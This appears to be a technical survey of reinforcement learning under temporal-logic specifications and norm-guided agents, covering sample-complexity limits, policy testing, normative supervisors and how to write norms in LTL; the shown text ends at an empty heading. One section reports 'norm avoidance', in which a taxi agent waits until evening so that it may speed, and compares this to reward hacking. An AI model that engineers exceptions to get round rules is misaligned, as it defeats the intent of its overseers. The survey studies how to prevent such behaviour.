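If the agent tries staying 10,000 times in B, the chance that it slips at least once is 1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1%. The other 99% of the time, its data are identical to data from A, so any learning algorithm has to treat the two environments alike. Staying falls 0.5 short of the best policy in B, and moving falls 0.5 short in A. Choosing either with equal probability falls 0.25 short in both. Therefore, no algorithm can guarantee, with 95% confidence, a policy within 0.2 of the best after 10,000 tries.

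A few million tries would distinguish A from B, but they would probably not be enough if the risk in B were one in a billion. For any number of tries fixed in advance, there is a risk small enough to go undetected.

Yang and colleagues turn this kind of argument into a general theorem. They consider algorithms that are probably approximately correct, in Fu and Topcu's sense, and that need a number of samples depending only on the formula, the numbers of states and actions, and the required accuracy and confidence. They prove that such an algorithm exists for an LTL formula if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies the formula. "The robot is outside the restricted area for the next two steps" meets this condition, but "always outside the restricted area" and "eventually at the goal" do not.

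Their proof uses two actions, one of which eventually leads to a goal and the other to a trap. Each try succeeds in leaving the current state with probability p, and otherwise nothing happens. Until the agent has left at least once, it cannot tell which action is which. To learn a good policy with confidence 1 − δ, it needs at least

N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p)

samples. At 95% confidence, that is 22 samples for p = 0.1 and about 2.3 million for p = 0.000001. As p approaches zero, the number grows without limit. Yang and colleagues then show how to label these states so that the same difficulty arises for any formula that no fixed number of steps can settle.

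Alur and colleagues independently proved the result for safety rules and traced it to a lack of robustness. With discounted rewards, a small error in the transition probabilities causes only a small error in a policy's value. With a safety rule, any error, however small, can make a policy look perfect when its real probability of keeping the rule is 0. An agent that mistakes B for A makes such an error, even though its transition probabilities are off by only one in a million.

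Learning a model first doesn't avoid the problem. The theorem of Yang and colleagues also covers algorithms with a simulator that can test any action in any state. The estimated transition function would leave out the transition that nobody has observed. Model-based and model-free methods share this limit because it comes from what the agent knows beforehand.

Perfect estimates of discounted values would not be enough either. Under the scheme of Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues with γ_B = 0.99, the guard's post in B has a value of 0.9999, because the robot collects a small reward at every step until it slips, which usually happens far in the future. The second post has a value of about 0.5, so the robot stays where it is. It would move to the second post only if γ_B were above roughly 0.999999.

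Yang and colleagues also tested whether existing model-free algorithms, including the one by Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, behave as the theorem predicts. In the environment with the goal and the trap, they varied p from 0.1 to 0.001 and the number of samples from 10 to 100,000. They repeated the training for each combination and counted how often the policy came within 0.1 of the best. With enough samples, the algorithm succeeded nearly every time, but the number it needed for a 90% success rate rose steeply as p fell. Someone who doesn't know p therefore cannot tell from the number of samples whether training has gone on long enough.

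The theorem concerns the worst possible environment and, for safety rules, a run that never ends, so it may matter less for a real robot. In environment B, for example, a guard on duty for 1,000 steps has a 99.9% chance of keeping the rule, which few people would call a failure. Alur and colleagues observe that learning from LTL often works well in practice and suggest that realistic environments may have extra structure that helps. But a designer who wants to rely on that structure has to specify it and explain why the robot's environment has it.

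A weaker guarantee would be that an algorithm eventually converges to the best policy, with no bound on how long this takes. Alur and colleagues listed this as an open problem for LTL in general, since the known methods converge only with suitable discount factors. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) provides a guarantee of optimality in the limit for the case of reaching a goal.

### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

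The simplest way to get a guarantee without knowing the transitions is to use a finite horizon. If the guard's shift lasts 1,000 steps, overlooking the one-in-a-million risk lowers the probability of keeping the rule by at most about 0.001. A transition too rare to show up in the data is unlikely to matter much before the shift ends. For such rules, Yang and colleagues reduce the problem to one with ordinary rewards over a fixed number of steps, for which algorithms with suitable guarantees already exist. Long horizons are clumsy to write in plain LTL, where "a holds for 100 steps" becomes a chain of 100 conditions, but other specification languages have shorter forms.

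Discounting the rule itself has a similar effect. Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, give later parts of a run less weight, which removes the sensitivity to tiny probabilities. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) covers a wider class of objectives, roughly those whose value one can calculate to any desired accuracy from a long enough first part of the run. But discounting changes the rule, because a discounted "always" tolerates violations in the distant future, which the designer may not have wanted.

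Keeping the original meaning of LTL requires some knowledge of the transitions. One option is to assume a minimum transition probability, as in the example of the open door missing from the floor plan. If the minimum is 0.01, 459 tries reveal any given transition with 99% confidence. If it is one in a million, the same confidence takes about 4.6 million tries. The assumption rules out environment B only if someone can justify a minimum above one in a million.

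The agent also has to reach a state before it can try actions there, and reaching it can take far longer than trying them. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, measure this difficulty by the recurrence time, the number of steps after which, with high probability, the agent has settled in an end component and visited every state in it twice. The agent's behaviour up to that point shows how it will behave from then on.

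The algorithm by Perez and colleagues needs only polynomially many samples if it is given the recurrence time. Like Fu and Topcu's, it learns an explicit model and treats unfamiliar actions as successes. Perez and colleagues tested it in a small grid where an agent had to keep returning to two places without falling into a trap. The product MDP had 12 states and 4 actions, and the recurrence time was 19 steps. Their formula requires about 71 million tries of an action in a given state before that action counts as known there. This guarantees, with 90% confidence, that the policy is within 0.3 of the best. The computation took about 40 minutes. Every policy they observed was optimal, so many fewer tries would probably have been enough.

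Perez and colleagues give an upper limit on the recurrence time for a designer who knows only the smallest transition probability, but this limit can be very loose because it depends on that probability raised to the power of the number of states. With 12 states and a smallest probability of 0.2, which is the chance of standing still in their grid, the limit is about 22 billion steps, while the actual recurrence time is 19. A lower bound on the probabilities therefore makes a guarantee possible in principle, but a useful guarantee requires better knowledge of how quickly the environment settles into its long-run behaviour.

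Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, also assume a known smallest probability, but they limit the total shortfall during learning. For each episode, they take the difference between the highest achievable probability of satisfying the formula and the probability under the current policy. The regret is the sum of these differences:

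R(K) = Σ (v* − vₖ), summed over episodes k = 1 to K

Here v* is the highest achievable probability and vₖ is the probability under the policy of episode k. The regret cannot exceed K. Under their algorithm it grows roughly as √K, so the average shortfall per episode approaches zero. Halving that average takes about four times as many episodes. The designer can stop training once the proven bound on the average is small enough.

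The algorithm first learns the transition graph and uses it to separate the end components in which the agent can satisfy the formula from the bad ones. In each episode, it calculates ranges for the transition probabilities from the data so far, assumes the most favourable values within them, and follows the resulting policy until a deadline. In a grid world, it approached the best policy in fewer episodes than the algorithm of Perez and colleagues. Low regret does not imply few violations, however, because the agent explores optimistically and the procedure sends it back to the start only after it has landed in a bad component.

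Knowing the transition graph beforehand solves the guard's problem, because in B the graph contains an arrow from the first post to the restricted area. But the graph is not enough for every LTL rule. For example, a robot may face two doors that rarely open. One leads to the goal nine times out of ten and otherwise to a trap, and the other has the reverse chances. The graph has the same arrows for both doors, and the robot learns nothing about these chances until a door opens, which may take any number of tries. Fu and Topcu's guarantee covers such cases only because the designer also supplies an estimate of the necessary horizon.

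### Testing a finished policy

A designer who can justify none of these assumptions can still test the policy after training by freezing it and using the automaton to count the episodes that break the rule. If the true violation rate were 1% per episode or more, the chance of seeing no violation in 299 episodes would be at most 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. So after 299 episodes without a violation, the designer can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. The test needs no transition model and works for any number of states, whether the policy is a table or a neural network.

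| Violation rate to rule out | Episodes needed without a violation |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | About 3 million |

The designer should fix the number of episodes in advance. A test that allows one violation needs 473 episodes to support the same 1% limit, so a designer who sees a violation in 299 episodes cannot just add a few more. Testing many policies and keeping one that passes is also misleading, so the chosen policy needs a fresh test. If 20 policies all have a true violation rate of 1%, the chance that at least one completes 299 episodes without a violation is about 64%.

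Even a properly conducted test applies only to the conditions in which it took place. The delivery robot's 299 clean runs on a dry floor don't show how it will behave on a freshly waxed one. The episodes also have to be independent, which they are not if the same lucky arrangement of furniture lasts through all of them. The limit applies to the risk in each episode, and that risk still adds up over many deliveries.

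Testing on the real robot can also cause harm, since a policy with a 1% violation rate would produce about three violations in 299 episodes. Testing in a simulator avoids this harm, but the result depends on how closely the simulator matches reality.

Testing a policy against a rule about infinite runs faces the same obstacle as learning one. Perez and colleagues describe a model-free way to estimate how often a fixed policy satisfies an LTL formula. The tester records many runs, each as long as the recurrence time, and counts those whose repeating part satisfies the formula. With 738 runs, the estimate is within 0.1 of the true value with 95% confidence. But the tester has to know the recurrence time, which is about 3 million steps for a guard that stays at its post in environment B. If the tester chose 1,000 steps instead, there would be about a three-in-four chance of seeing no violation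 in 299 runs, even though the guard is certain to break the rule eventually.

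## Norm-guided agents that learn violations from experience

An LTL formula is either satisfied or violated, but the rules that people follow also have exceptions, definitions and priorities. Norm-guided agents learn to follow such rules, called norms, without a transition function. During training, a program infers violations from the written norms and reports each one to the agent. The agent learns to predict violations the same way it learns to predict reward, and uses both predictions to choose its actions.

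### Obligations, exceptions and definitions

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) introduces norms with the traffic rule that drivers must not proceed at a red light but may turn right if it is safe. The rule combines a prohibition, which amounts to an obligation not to do something, with a permission that works as an exception to the prohibition. Obligations, prohibitions and permissions are regulative norms, and most are conditional. The conditional obligation O(p | q) means that p is obligatory when q holds.

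A program cannot apply this exception yet, because it lacks the information that turning right is a way of proceeding. A constitutive norm supplies this information by stating that one thing counts as another, here that turning right counts as proceeding. Another might state that moving within 1 metre of an object counts as unsafe. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) gives an example about medical records, in which a rule prohibits violating patient privacy and a log records that someone opened a certain file. The program can detect a violation only if it also has the norm that opening this file counts as violating patient privacy.

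### Conclusions that can be overridden

Neufeld writes norms in defeasible deontic logic. "Deontic" means that the logic deals with obligation and permission, and "defeasible" that further information can overturn a conclusion. The logic has three types of rule:

- A strict rule (→) has no exceptions: a sparrow is a bird.
- A defeasible rule (⇒) normally holds: a bird flies.
- A defeater (⇝) only blocks a conclusion. If the bird is a penguin, we can no longer conclude that it flies.

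If two rules conflict, the designer can also specify which one wins. One way to write the traffic rule is as follows:

1. red ⇒ O(¬proceed)
2. O(¬proceed) ⇒ O(¬right)
3. red, safe ⇝ O(right)

Under the second rule, turning right counts as proceeding, so a ban on proceeding normally also bans turning right. Suppose the light is red and no object is near. The first rule forbids proceeding, and the second would forbid turning right, but the defeater blocks that conclusion. If a cyclist is instead half a metre away, the label "safe" is missing, so the defeater does not apply and the car must not turn right. Driving straight on is forbidden in both cases, because it also counts as proceeding and has no exception.

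The designer adds an exception by adding a rule, without changing the others. SPINdle, a theorem prover for this logic, computes all the conclusions in time proportional to the size of the rule set.

### The normative supervisor

In 2021 Neufeld, Bartocci, Ciabattoni and Governatori introduced the normative supervisor, which uses these conclusions to filter an agent's actions. *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, 2023) describes how it works. Whenever the agent enters a state, a program turns the state's labels into facts and combines them with the norms. It also adds rules that allow only one action at a time, so an obligation to brake implies a ban on every other action. SPINdle then derives which actions the norms forbid, and the program removes them from the agent's options. The agent takes the remaining action with the highest learned value.

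When every action is forbidden, the supervisor scores each one by how many norms it respects and how many it breaks, and permits only the "lesser evil". Neufeld compares this to a principle of the ancient Indian Mīmāṃsā school, which resolved conflicts between commands in the Vedas by preferring the command that clashed with the fewest others.

The supervisor needs only the current state's labels, the available actions and the norms, so it can filter the actions of an already trained agent even if the transition function is unknown.

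But without information about where actions lead, the supervisor can only prevent actions that are immediately problematic, as Neufeld acknowledges. It would not help the delivery robot, because no norm forbids driving to the edge, and once the robot is there, neither "forward" nor "back" is forbidden in itself. The supervisor would permit both, and the robot would still end up in the restricted area in one run out of ten. The designer could add a norm against driving to the edge, but would first have to know that the edge is slippery.

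Neufeld illustrates the problem with a self-driving car whose planned route includes a private road. The supervisor stops the car only when it reaches the private road, so it has to turn back. If the street leading there is one-way, the car must either trespass or reverse illegally. It could have avoided both violations by taking a different route from the start.

### Learning expected violations

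In norm-guided reinforcement learning, which Neufeld introduced in 2022, the supervisor comments on the agent's actions instead of restricting them. At each training step, the agent receives its usual reward and a violation signal v, which is −1 if the step broke a norm and 0 otherwise. It keeps two tables, Q_R for expected reward and Q_V for expected violations, and updates both by Q-learning. For Q_V, the violation signal takes the place of the reward:

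Q_V(s, a) ← Q_V(s, a) + α [ v + γ max Q_V(s′, a′) − Q_V(s, a) ]

Violations have negative values, so the action with the highest Q_V has the fewest expected violations. Alcaraz recommends setting γ to 1 for Q_V when episodes are finite, so that a distant but unavoidable violation counts as much as an immediate one.

Neufeld's supervisor judges an action in the state where the agent takes it. Whether the delivery robot breaks its rule depends on where the action leads, so we set v to −1 when a step ends in the restricted area. After enough training, the tables settle near these values:

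| State | Action | Q_R | Q_V |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | short | 9 | −0.05 |
| start | long | 6 | 0 |
| edge | forward | 9 | −0.1 |
| edge | back | 8.55 | −0.05 |
| detour | forward | 6 | 0 |

The last column contains the same numbers that the probabilistic shield calculated from the transition function, apart from the minus sign. The agent learned these values without storing any transitions. They match because a run can contain at most one violation. In longer tasks, Q_V estimates the number of violations, which can be greater than 1.

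### Choosing between reward and compliance

To choose an action, the agent uses thresholded lexicographic selection. "Lexicographic" means that it compares actions by the most important value first, as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter. For a threshold C, the agent does the following:

1. Keep all actions with Q_V(s, a) ≥ C.
2. If there are none, keep those with the highest Q_V.
3. Among the actions that remain, take the one with the highest Q_R.

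Neufeld sets C to 0. Since Q_V is never positive, the agent then always minimises expected violations and uses reward only to break ties. The robot keeps only "long" at the start, so it takes the long way.

With this rule, the size of the penalty makes no difference, so the designer doesn't have to find one that is large enough. If each violation counted as −1,000 instead of −1, every entry in Q_V would be multiplied by 1,000, but their order would stay the same. Neufeld proves this in general.

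Neufeld also tests choosing actions by a weighted sum of the two values, Q_R + w · Q_V. A suitable weight w exists whenever full priority for the norms is achievable, but someone has to find it. With the values in the table, the sum favours "long" only if w is above 60.

A threshold below 0 can go badly wrong. With C = −0.06, the robot picks "short" for its higher reward, but at the edge "forward" fails the threshold, so the robot turns back. It repeats this until it slips, which a shield with a threshold of 0.06 would also allow. This happens because the values in the two tables are based on different later actions. The reward of 9 for "short" is based on going forward, while the −0.05 is based on turning back and then taking the long way. One could avoid this by updating both tables with the action that the selection rule would choose. "Short" would then be worth at most 0.95 × 6 = 5.7,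 and the robot would prefer "long".

### Learning by violating

The agent can learn about violations only by committing them. Trying "forward" a hundred times at the edge results in about ten violations, and trying "back" a hundred times results in about five.

The robot also learns slowly that the short way is dangerous. If both tables start at zero, Q_V for "short" stays at zero until the robot has slipped with both actions at the edge, because the update uses the value of the safer action. After a first slip with "forward", the robot switches to "back", which still looks harmless, and moves back and forth until it slips with "back" too, which takes 20 tries on average.

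For much rarer slips, such as the guard robot's one in a million per step, Q_V would stay at 0 until the first slip. Norm-guided agents therefore have the same limit as other methods that start without knowledge of the transitions.

### Experiments with Pac-Man

Neufeld tested the approach on a Pac-Man game with a 5 × 3 grid and one ghost that moves at random. Pac-Man earns 500 points for eating all the food and loses 500 if the ghost catches it. After eating a power pellet, Pac-Man can eat the ghost for another 200 points, but a norm requires Pac-Man to be benevolent. Under two constitutive norms, eating the ghost counts as eating a person, and eating a person is not benevolent.

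The agents trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games, with or without the supervisor as a filter:

| Agent | Filter during the test | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Norm-guided | No | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Q-learning | Yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Norm-guided | Yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The lexicographic and weighted-sum agents produced identical results. Without the filter, norm guidance reduced ghosts eaten by five-sixths but did not come close to eliminating violations. With the filter, violations almost disappeared, which suggests that the unfiltered agent usually had a compliant action available but had not learned to choose it. The one ghost eaten in 1,000 games was eaten by accident, when Pac-Man collided with it just as he ate the power pellet.

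The filter alone prevented every violation, but it greatly lowered the score of an agent that had learned to play without norms. Norm-guided training avoids much of this loss because the agent can plan around the norms. Neufeld therefore recommends using both together. Norm-guided agents trained with an explicit permission to eat the blue ghost, in addition to the other norms, ate as many ghosts as plain Q-learning agents.

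A larger maze with two ghosts had too many states for a table, so Neufeld estimated the values from a few features, such as the number of ghosts nearby. The agents trained for 300 games. The plain Q-learning agent ate 1.67 ghosts per game. Filtering its actions reduced this to 0.043, norm-guided training with a weighted sum to 0.034, and the two together to 0.021. In this maze, Pac-Man can get trapped between two edible ghosts and have to eat one of them. The norm-guided agent can learn to stay out of some of these traps, while the filter reacts too late to avoid them.

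Lexicographic selection with a threshold of 0 failed in the larger maze. Pac-Man stayed at its starting position, where it could not break any norm.

### When every option breaks a norm

A contrary-to-duty obligation is a norm that comes into force when someone has violated another norm. In a well-known philosophical example, people must not kill, but if they do, they must kill gently.

The original norm-guided agent handles such cases badly, because v is −1 whether a step breaks one norm or several. Neufeld shows this with a game in which a merchant must stay out of dangerous areas. If bandits attack it there, it must negotiate by handing over its goods. The map forces the merchant through one dangerous area. Being there is already a violation, so fighting and handing over the goods get the same Q_V. The agent fights because it earns more by keeping its goods.

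Counting the norms that each action violates solves this problem. Fighting breaks two norms, while handing over the goods breaks only one. The agent now takes the actions with the highest Q_V, keeps those that break the fewest norms at the current step, and picks the one with the highest Q_R. With this rule, the merchant hands over its goods.

Q_V still comes first because it accounts for future violations. On a map with four dangerous areas, the merchant entered one it could have avoided, because going around it would have led through two others. But Q_V counts only how many steps contain a violation, not how many norms are broken, so the agent prefers breaking five norms in one step to breaking one norm in each of two steps. Neufeld suggests weighting violations as future work, although this would bring back the problem of choosing the weights.

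The 2024 paper also corrects how the supervisor recognises violations. The earlier version had to derive that a particular action is forbidden, which fails when an obligation can be fulfilled in several ways. Suppose singing to the bandits and handing over the goods both count as negotiating. If the supervisor turned the obligation to negotiate into an obligation to do each, each would forbid the other, since the merchant can do only one thing at a time. The new version assumes that the agent takes a given action and checks whether something obligatory remains unfulfilled, so it allows both actions.

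Calling a theorem prover at every step is slow, so Neufeld calculates the number of violations in advance for every combination of relevant labels and actions and stores the results in a look-up table. For the merchant, this took about half a second and cut the time for 3,000 training episodes from 4.5 seconds to 0.02 seconds. The table contains no information about transitions, but its size doubles with each additional basic fact in the norms, so it can become too large for complicated sets of norms.

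### Letting stakeholders argue about exceptions

In the methods described so far, a single author decides when each norm applies. But a taxi company and the police may disagree about when a taxi may stop on the road. Alcaraz developed π-NoCCHIO for such cases. It combines a norm-guided agent with a debate between avatars, which are models of the stakeholders.

Each avatar contains rules that turn facts into arguments, and a list of which arguments defeat which. The company's avatar contains the argument that the norm against stopping does not apply because the vehicle is a taxi. Its rules remove this exception if the taxi is not in service, and the police avatar's rules remove it if there is a parking space nearby.

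The program first collects the arguments that apply to the current state. It accepts those that no other argument attacks, discards the ones they defeat, and repeats this until nothing changes. If a taxi stops on the road next to a nearly empty car park, no other argument attacks the parking argument, which defeats the taxi exception, so the norm applies and the agent receives a violation signal of −1. When two arguments defeat each other, a ranking of the stakeholders can break the tie. If the norm's status is still undecided, the program treats the norm as not applying.

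The avatars debate only the state the agent has reached, so they do not have to predict the outcomes of actions. After training, the designer can remove them to keep the stakeholders' reasoning private. The designer can also reconnect them later to investigate an accident.

Alcaraz tested the design in a 10 × 10 grid where a taxi had to deliver a passenger. The norms prohibited driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. Each agent trained for two million steps, which took about ten minutes. There were four versions of the task:

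- In the first, the agent quickly learned to avoid violations, and its final policy earned 77 of the 79 points possible without breaking a norm. It lost two points because it could not tell exactly when morning would end.
- In the second, waiting cost nothing until the passenger was on board. The agent earned the maximum of 140.5 without a violation.
- In the third, a simulated human sometimes enforced the speed limit even though an exception applied. The agent learned to obey.
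- The fourth offered a short cut across the pavement. The strict agent did not use it, but one that tolerated a single violation did and earned more.

The second agent in the last test used a variant of the selection rule that keeps every action whose Q_V is within a margin δ of the best. Alcaraz introduced the margin partly because learned values are rarely exact, so a strict rule can reject an action over a meaningless difference. But the margin applies separately at each step, so the added risk can accumulate. With δ = 0.06, the delivery robot may choose "short", which is 0.05 worse than "long", and then "forward", which is 0.05 worse than "back", and end up with a risk of 0.1 per run.

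The taxi experiments show that the design can work, but they compare only two variants of the same agent and assess the final behaviour in a single run. Alcaraz lists formal guarantees as future work. For now, a designer who wants a limit on the violation rate has to test the finished policy over many episodes.

### Creating an exception to escape a norm

In the second version of the taxi task, a taxi that was running late in the evening was allowed to speed. The agent waited until evening to fetch its passenger so that it could drive fast. Its designer had not intended this, but the agent broke no norm because the exception was valid.

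Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. It resembles reward hacking, in which an agent finds an unintended way to earn reward, but here the agent exploits the norms. A tram that may exceed the speed limit only when it is late could make itself late by waiting at a stop for more passengers, and then speed. A Pac-Man that may eat an orange ghost only in self-defence could walk up to one on purpose and then eat it. Q_V cannot detect this behaviour because it records violations, and an act under a valid exception is not a violation.

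The definition covers actions that go against a norm while an exception is in force. Such an action is norm avoidance unless the agent has one of two excuses:

- Something outside the agent's control caused the exception, and the agent cannot reach its goal in a way that complies with the norm.
- The agent caused the exception while pursuing a legitimate goal by compliant means, and it had no other compliant way to reach that goal without causing the exception.

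Read literally, Alcaraz's wording would require both excuses at once, but the test cases treat either one as sufficient.

To apply the definition, the agent learns further tables. One predicts actions against a norm even when an exception excuses them, and another predicts exceptions. The agent counts as responsible for an exception if it chose an action that made the exception more likely than necessary. Alcaraz proposes three orders of priority that use this information, and compares them with an agent that only maximises reward:

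| Agent | Priorities, from highest to lowest | Correct cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | Reward | 1 of 6 |
| Lex | Few violations; few excused breaches where the agent caused the exception; reward | 4 of 6 |
| Lex-C | As Lex, but before reward: reaching goals; few breaches of any kind | 5 of 6 |
| Lex-O | As Lex-C, but forgives breaches if the agent caused the exception while pursuing another goal | 6 of 6 |

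In one case, cars may use the pavement because an obstacle blocks the road, although a longer detour exists. Lex drives on the pavement because it did not cause the obstacle. Lex-C and Lex-O take the detour. In another case, a household may buy electricity from the national grid only if it has used less than the optimal amount from a shared pool. The household uses less because it gives some to its neighbours. Only Lex-O buys from the grid. Alcaraz considers this correct because the household had a good reason for triggering the exception. Anyone who disagrees can use Lex-C, which they would consider right in all six cases.

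The six cases are tiny deterministic environments, and Alcaraz built them from the same distinctions as the orderings. The perfect score therefore shows that Lex-O implements the definition, but not that it would stop the taxi from waiting for the evening, a scenario that was not among the cases. Lex-C and Lex-O also require the designer to mark the goal states. None of the three prevents two agents from triggering exceptions for each other.

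### What the designer still has to provide

Norm-guided agents need no transition function, but they depend on correct labels and must be able to observe the facts their norms depend on. In the larger Pac-Man maze, Neufeld added a permission to eat blue ghosts but not orange ones. The agent's features recorded how many ghosts were nearby but not their colour, so it kept avoiding both. With separate features for each colour, it ate 0.813 blue ghosts per game and 0.020 orange ones. Choosing such features by hand could be unworkable in complex environments.

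Someone also has to write the norms. Alcaraz thinks this requires significant expert knowledge, though less than supplying or learning the transitions. An algorithm in the same thesis extracts exceptions from records of past behaviour, but it needs the norm itself as input. After training, the agent's tables no longer show which norm an action would break. Neufeld suggests running the supervisor again whenever the agent commits a violation, to record which norms were in force and what else the agent could have done. If the norms are wrong, the designer has to correct them and retrain the agent.

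The designer must also choose a threshold or a margin, and Alcaraz calls the choice of threshold arbitrary. At one extreme Pac-Man stays still, and at the other the delivery robot shuttles back and forth until it slips.

Training also has to take place where violations are tolerable, usually in a simulator. Using the supervisor as a filter during training would prevent actions that the norms forbid outright, but not the robot's slips, because these follow from actions that no norm forbids.

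Finally, the supervisor reasons only about the present. Neufeld notes that defeasible deontic logic, as used here, cannot handle obligations that extend over time. To follow the rule about wet wheels and the carpet, the robot would need a "wet wheels" label in every state, and another program would have to keep track of the spill. An automaton can keep track of it, and normative restraining bolts use one automaton for each norm.

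## Writing norms in temporal logic without a transition model

An automaton can track a norm only if the designer can write the norm in temporal logic, and logicians disagree about whether that is possible. LTL formulas describe what happens rather than what ought to happen. An obligation stays in force when somebody breaks it, but the formula "always p" is false on a run in which p fails even once.

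### The privacy act

Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, makes the case against LTL with an invented privacy act:

- Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
- Destroying illegally collected personal information before looking at it excuses the collection.
- Nobody may collect medical information unless they have permission to collect personal information.

Suppose a company without a court order collects both personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread. Destroying it excuses the offence of collecting it. But the company never had permission to collect it, so it had no right to collect the medical information either. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, who all agreed that the company had acted illegally.

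To translate the act, Governatori writes prohibitions with "always". In most deontic logics, an action is permitted if there is no obligation to refrain from it. Since "not always not p" is equivalent to "eventually p", the permission to do p becomes F p. The third section then turns into two formulas:

G ¬personal → G ¬medical

F personal → F medical

The company's run satisfies the first formula because the condition is false, and the second because the company did collect medical information. It also satisfies the formulas for the other two sections, so it passes every test even though the company broke the law. This happens because collecting personal information makes "eventually personal" true, which counts as permission in this translation.

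Natasha Alechina, Mehdi Dastani and Brian Logan reply in the Journal of Applied Logics' *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2018), a special issue, that the paradox only defeats the reading of "obligatory" as "always true" and "permitted" as "eventually true". They use LTL to sort runs into compliant and violating ones instead. Two formulas in this style are enough for the act:

G (medical → order)

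G ((personal ∧ ¬order) → (¬read U destroyed))

The company's run violates the first formula. Permission appears in neither formula, because whoever wrote them had already worked out that it depends on the court order.

Governatori anticipated this reply. He concedes that his paradox rules out only one translation, and that one could derive formulas from a list of compliant runs. He considers this useless, because people would have to decide which runs comply before writing the formula, and checking the same runs against it would then tell them nothing new. But the check could tell them something new if the formula is meant for an agent whose behaviour nobody has examined yet. The objection that people must first decide which runs comply is harder to dismiss, because working out what a large set of norms requires is most of the work.

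### Why no formula can stand for an obligation

In *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni prove that no LTL formula can mean "p is obligatory when q", but they also show how to describe the compliant runs.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose there were a formula Ob(p, q) with that meaning, satisfied by exactly the runs that comply with the obligation. Take any obligation that at least one run complies with. This run satisfies Ob(p, q). The negation, ¬Ob(p, q), would mean "p is not obligatory when q", which is a permission. No run can violate a permission, so this run also complies with it and must satisfy ¬Ob(p, q). But no run satisfies both a formula and its negation, so Ob(p, q) cannot exist.

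The argument works only if compliance and truth have to match for permissions as well as for obligations. A designer who just wants to pick out the runs that comply with O(p | q) can drop this demand and use

G (q → p)

Neufeld and colleagues call such a formula a compliance specification. It differs in meaning from the obligation, because its negation describes runs that violate the norm rather than a permission to ignore it. The difference doesn't matter for a shield or a learning algorithm, which only has to distinguish compliant runs from noncompliant ones.

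### Leaving the reasoning to a theorem prover

A single exception is easy to add by hand, like the fire alarm in the carpet rule. For a larger set of norms, with definitions and priorities, Neufeld and colleagues have a program do the work. It uses SPINdle, the normative supervisor's theorem prover, so nobody has to decide case by case what the norms require:

1. List every possible set of labels.
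2. Give each set to the prover as facts, together with the norms.
3. Mark the set as bad if the prover derives an obligation but cannot derive that the obligation is fulfilled.
4. Write a formula that keeps the agent out of every state with a bad set of labels.

With n labels there are 2ⁿ sets, so the program calls the prover 1,024 times for ten labels and over a billion times for thirty. It has to do this only once, before training. It needs no transition function, because it checks all sets of labels, including those that never occur.

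The paper makes an error in building the formula, because it bans a bad set by listing only the labels in that set. For example, if the labels are "personal" and "order", and collecting personal information without an order is illegal, the program marks the set that contains only "personal" as bad. The resulting formula, G ¬personal, also bans collection with an order. To preserve the exception, the formula must also include the missing label, as in G ¬(personal ∧ ¬order).

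Norms about actions are harder to express because labels describe states. If a car must stop at a red light, the program marks every state with a red light as bad, since the prover cannot derive from the labels that the car is stopping. The program also misses violations of a ban on drinking while driving if drinking is an action and not a label.

A second algorithm therefore tries every action with every set of labels. LTL as used here has no names for actions, so the program replaces each action with a description of the change it causes. Picking up wood, for example, becomes "there is wood here now, and at the next step someone has collected it". This reintroduces some knowledge of transitions, because the designer has to know what each action does. The description can also match changes caused by other actions. Felling a tree turns a place with a tree into a place with wood, but a ban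 on that change would also stop the agent from walking from a tree to a neighbouring place that already has wood.

### The pacifist merchant

Neufeld and colleagues tried the method on the first version of the merchant game. The merchant crosses a forest, gathers wood and ore, and sells them at a market on the far side. It can fight the bandits, hand over its goods, or try to escape, but escape always fails.

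An environmental norm caused no difficulty. Carrying off wood counted as deforestation unless the merchant had no wood yet. The best path under the compliance formula matched the behaviour that the normative supervisor produced, and the merchant arrived with exactly one piece of wood. The merchant still felled other trees on the way, because the game rewards felling and the norm covered only carrying wood off. Adding felling to the definition of deforestation stopped this.

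The "pacifist" norms are harder. Like the norm-guided merchant, the pacifist merchant must stay out of danger and has a contrary-to-duty obligation to negotiate if it is in danger. One dangerous area lies across the only way out, but the merchant can avoid a second by giving up some resources. It should therefore enter the first area and negotiate there, then go around the second.

If the formula requires full compliance, it reduces to

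G ¬danger

and the merchant cannot leave the area around its home. The obligation to negotiate has no effect, because a run that satisfies this formula never triggers it. Neufeld and colleagues prove that this happens whenever a formula demands full compliance with a norm and its contrary-to-duty obligation.

They also try weak compliance, which accepts a violation if the agent then fulfils the associated contrary-to-duty obligation. The formula no longer bans danger and only requires the merchant to hand over its goods whenever it is in danger. The best path under this formula goes through both dangerous areas. Weak compliance suits the privacy act, where destroying the data excuses the offence, but not the gentle murder example, where killing gently does not excuse the killing.

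Both versions fail because a formula only separates runs that satisfy it from runs that violate it, while the norms rank at least three kinds of run: staying out of danger, entering and negotiating, and entering and fighting. Rewriting the norm as "enter danger only where there is no way round" would require the transition graph, because whether there is a way round depends on the map.

The normative supervisor led the merchant along the intended path, but the comparison is uneven. The supervisor guided a learning agent, while Neufeld and colleagues chose the best paths under the LTL formulas by hand. They did not run a shield because the tool they had in mind was still under development. The study is therefore good evidence of what the formulas allow, but not of how well a shielded agent would learn under them.

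### Restraining bolts

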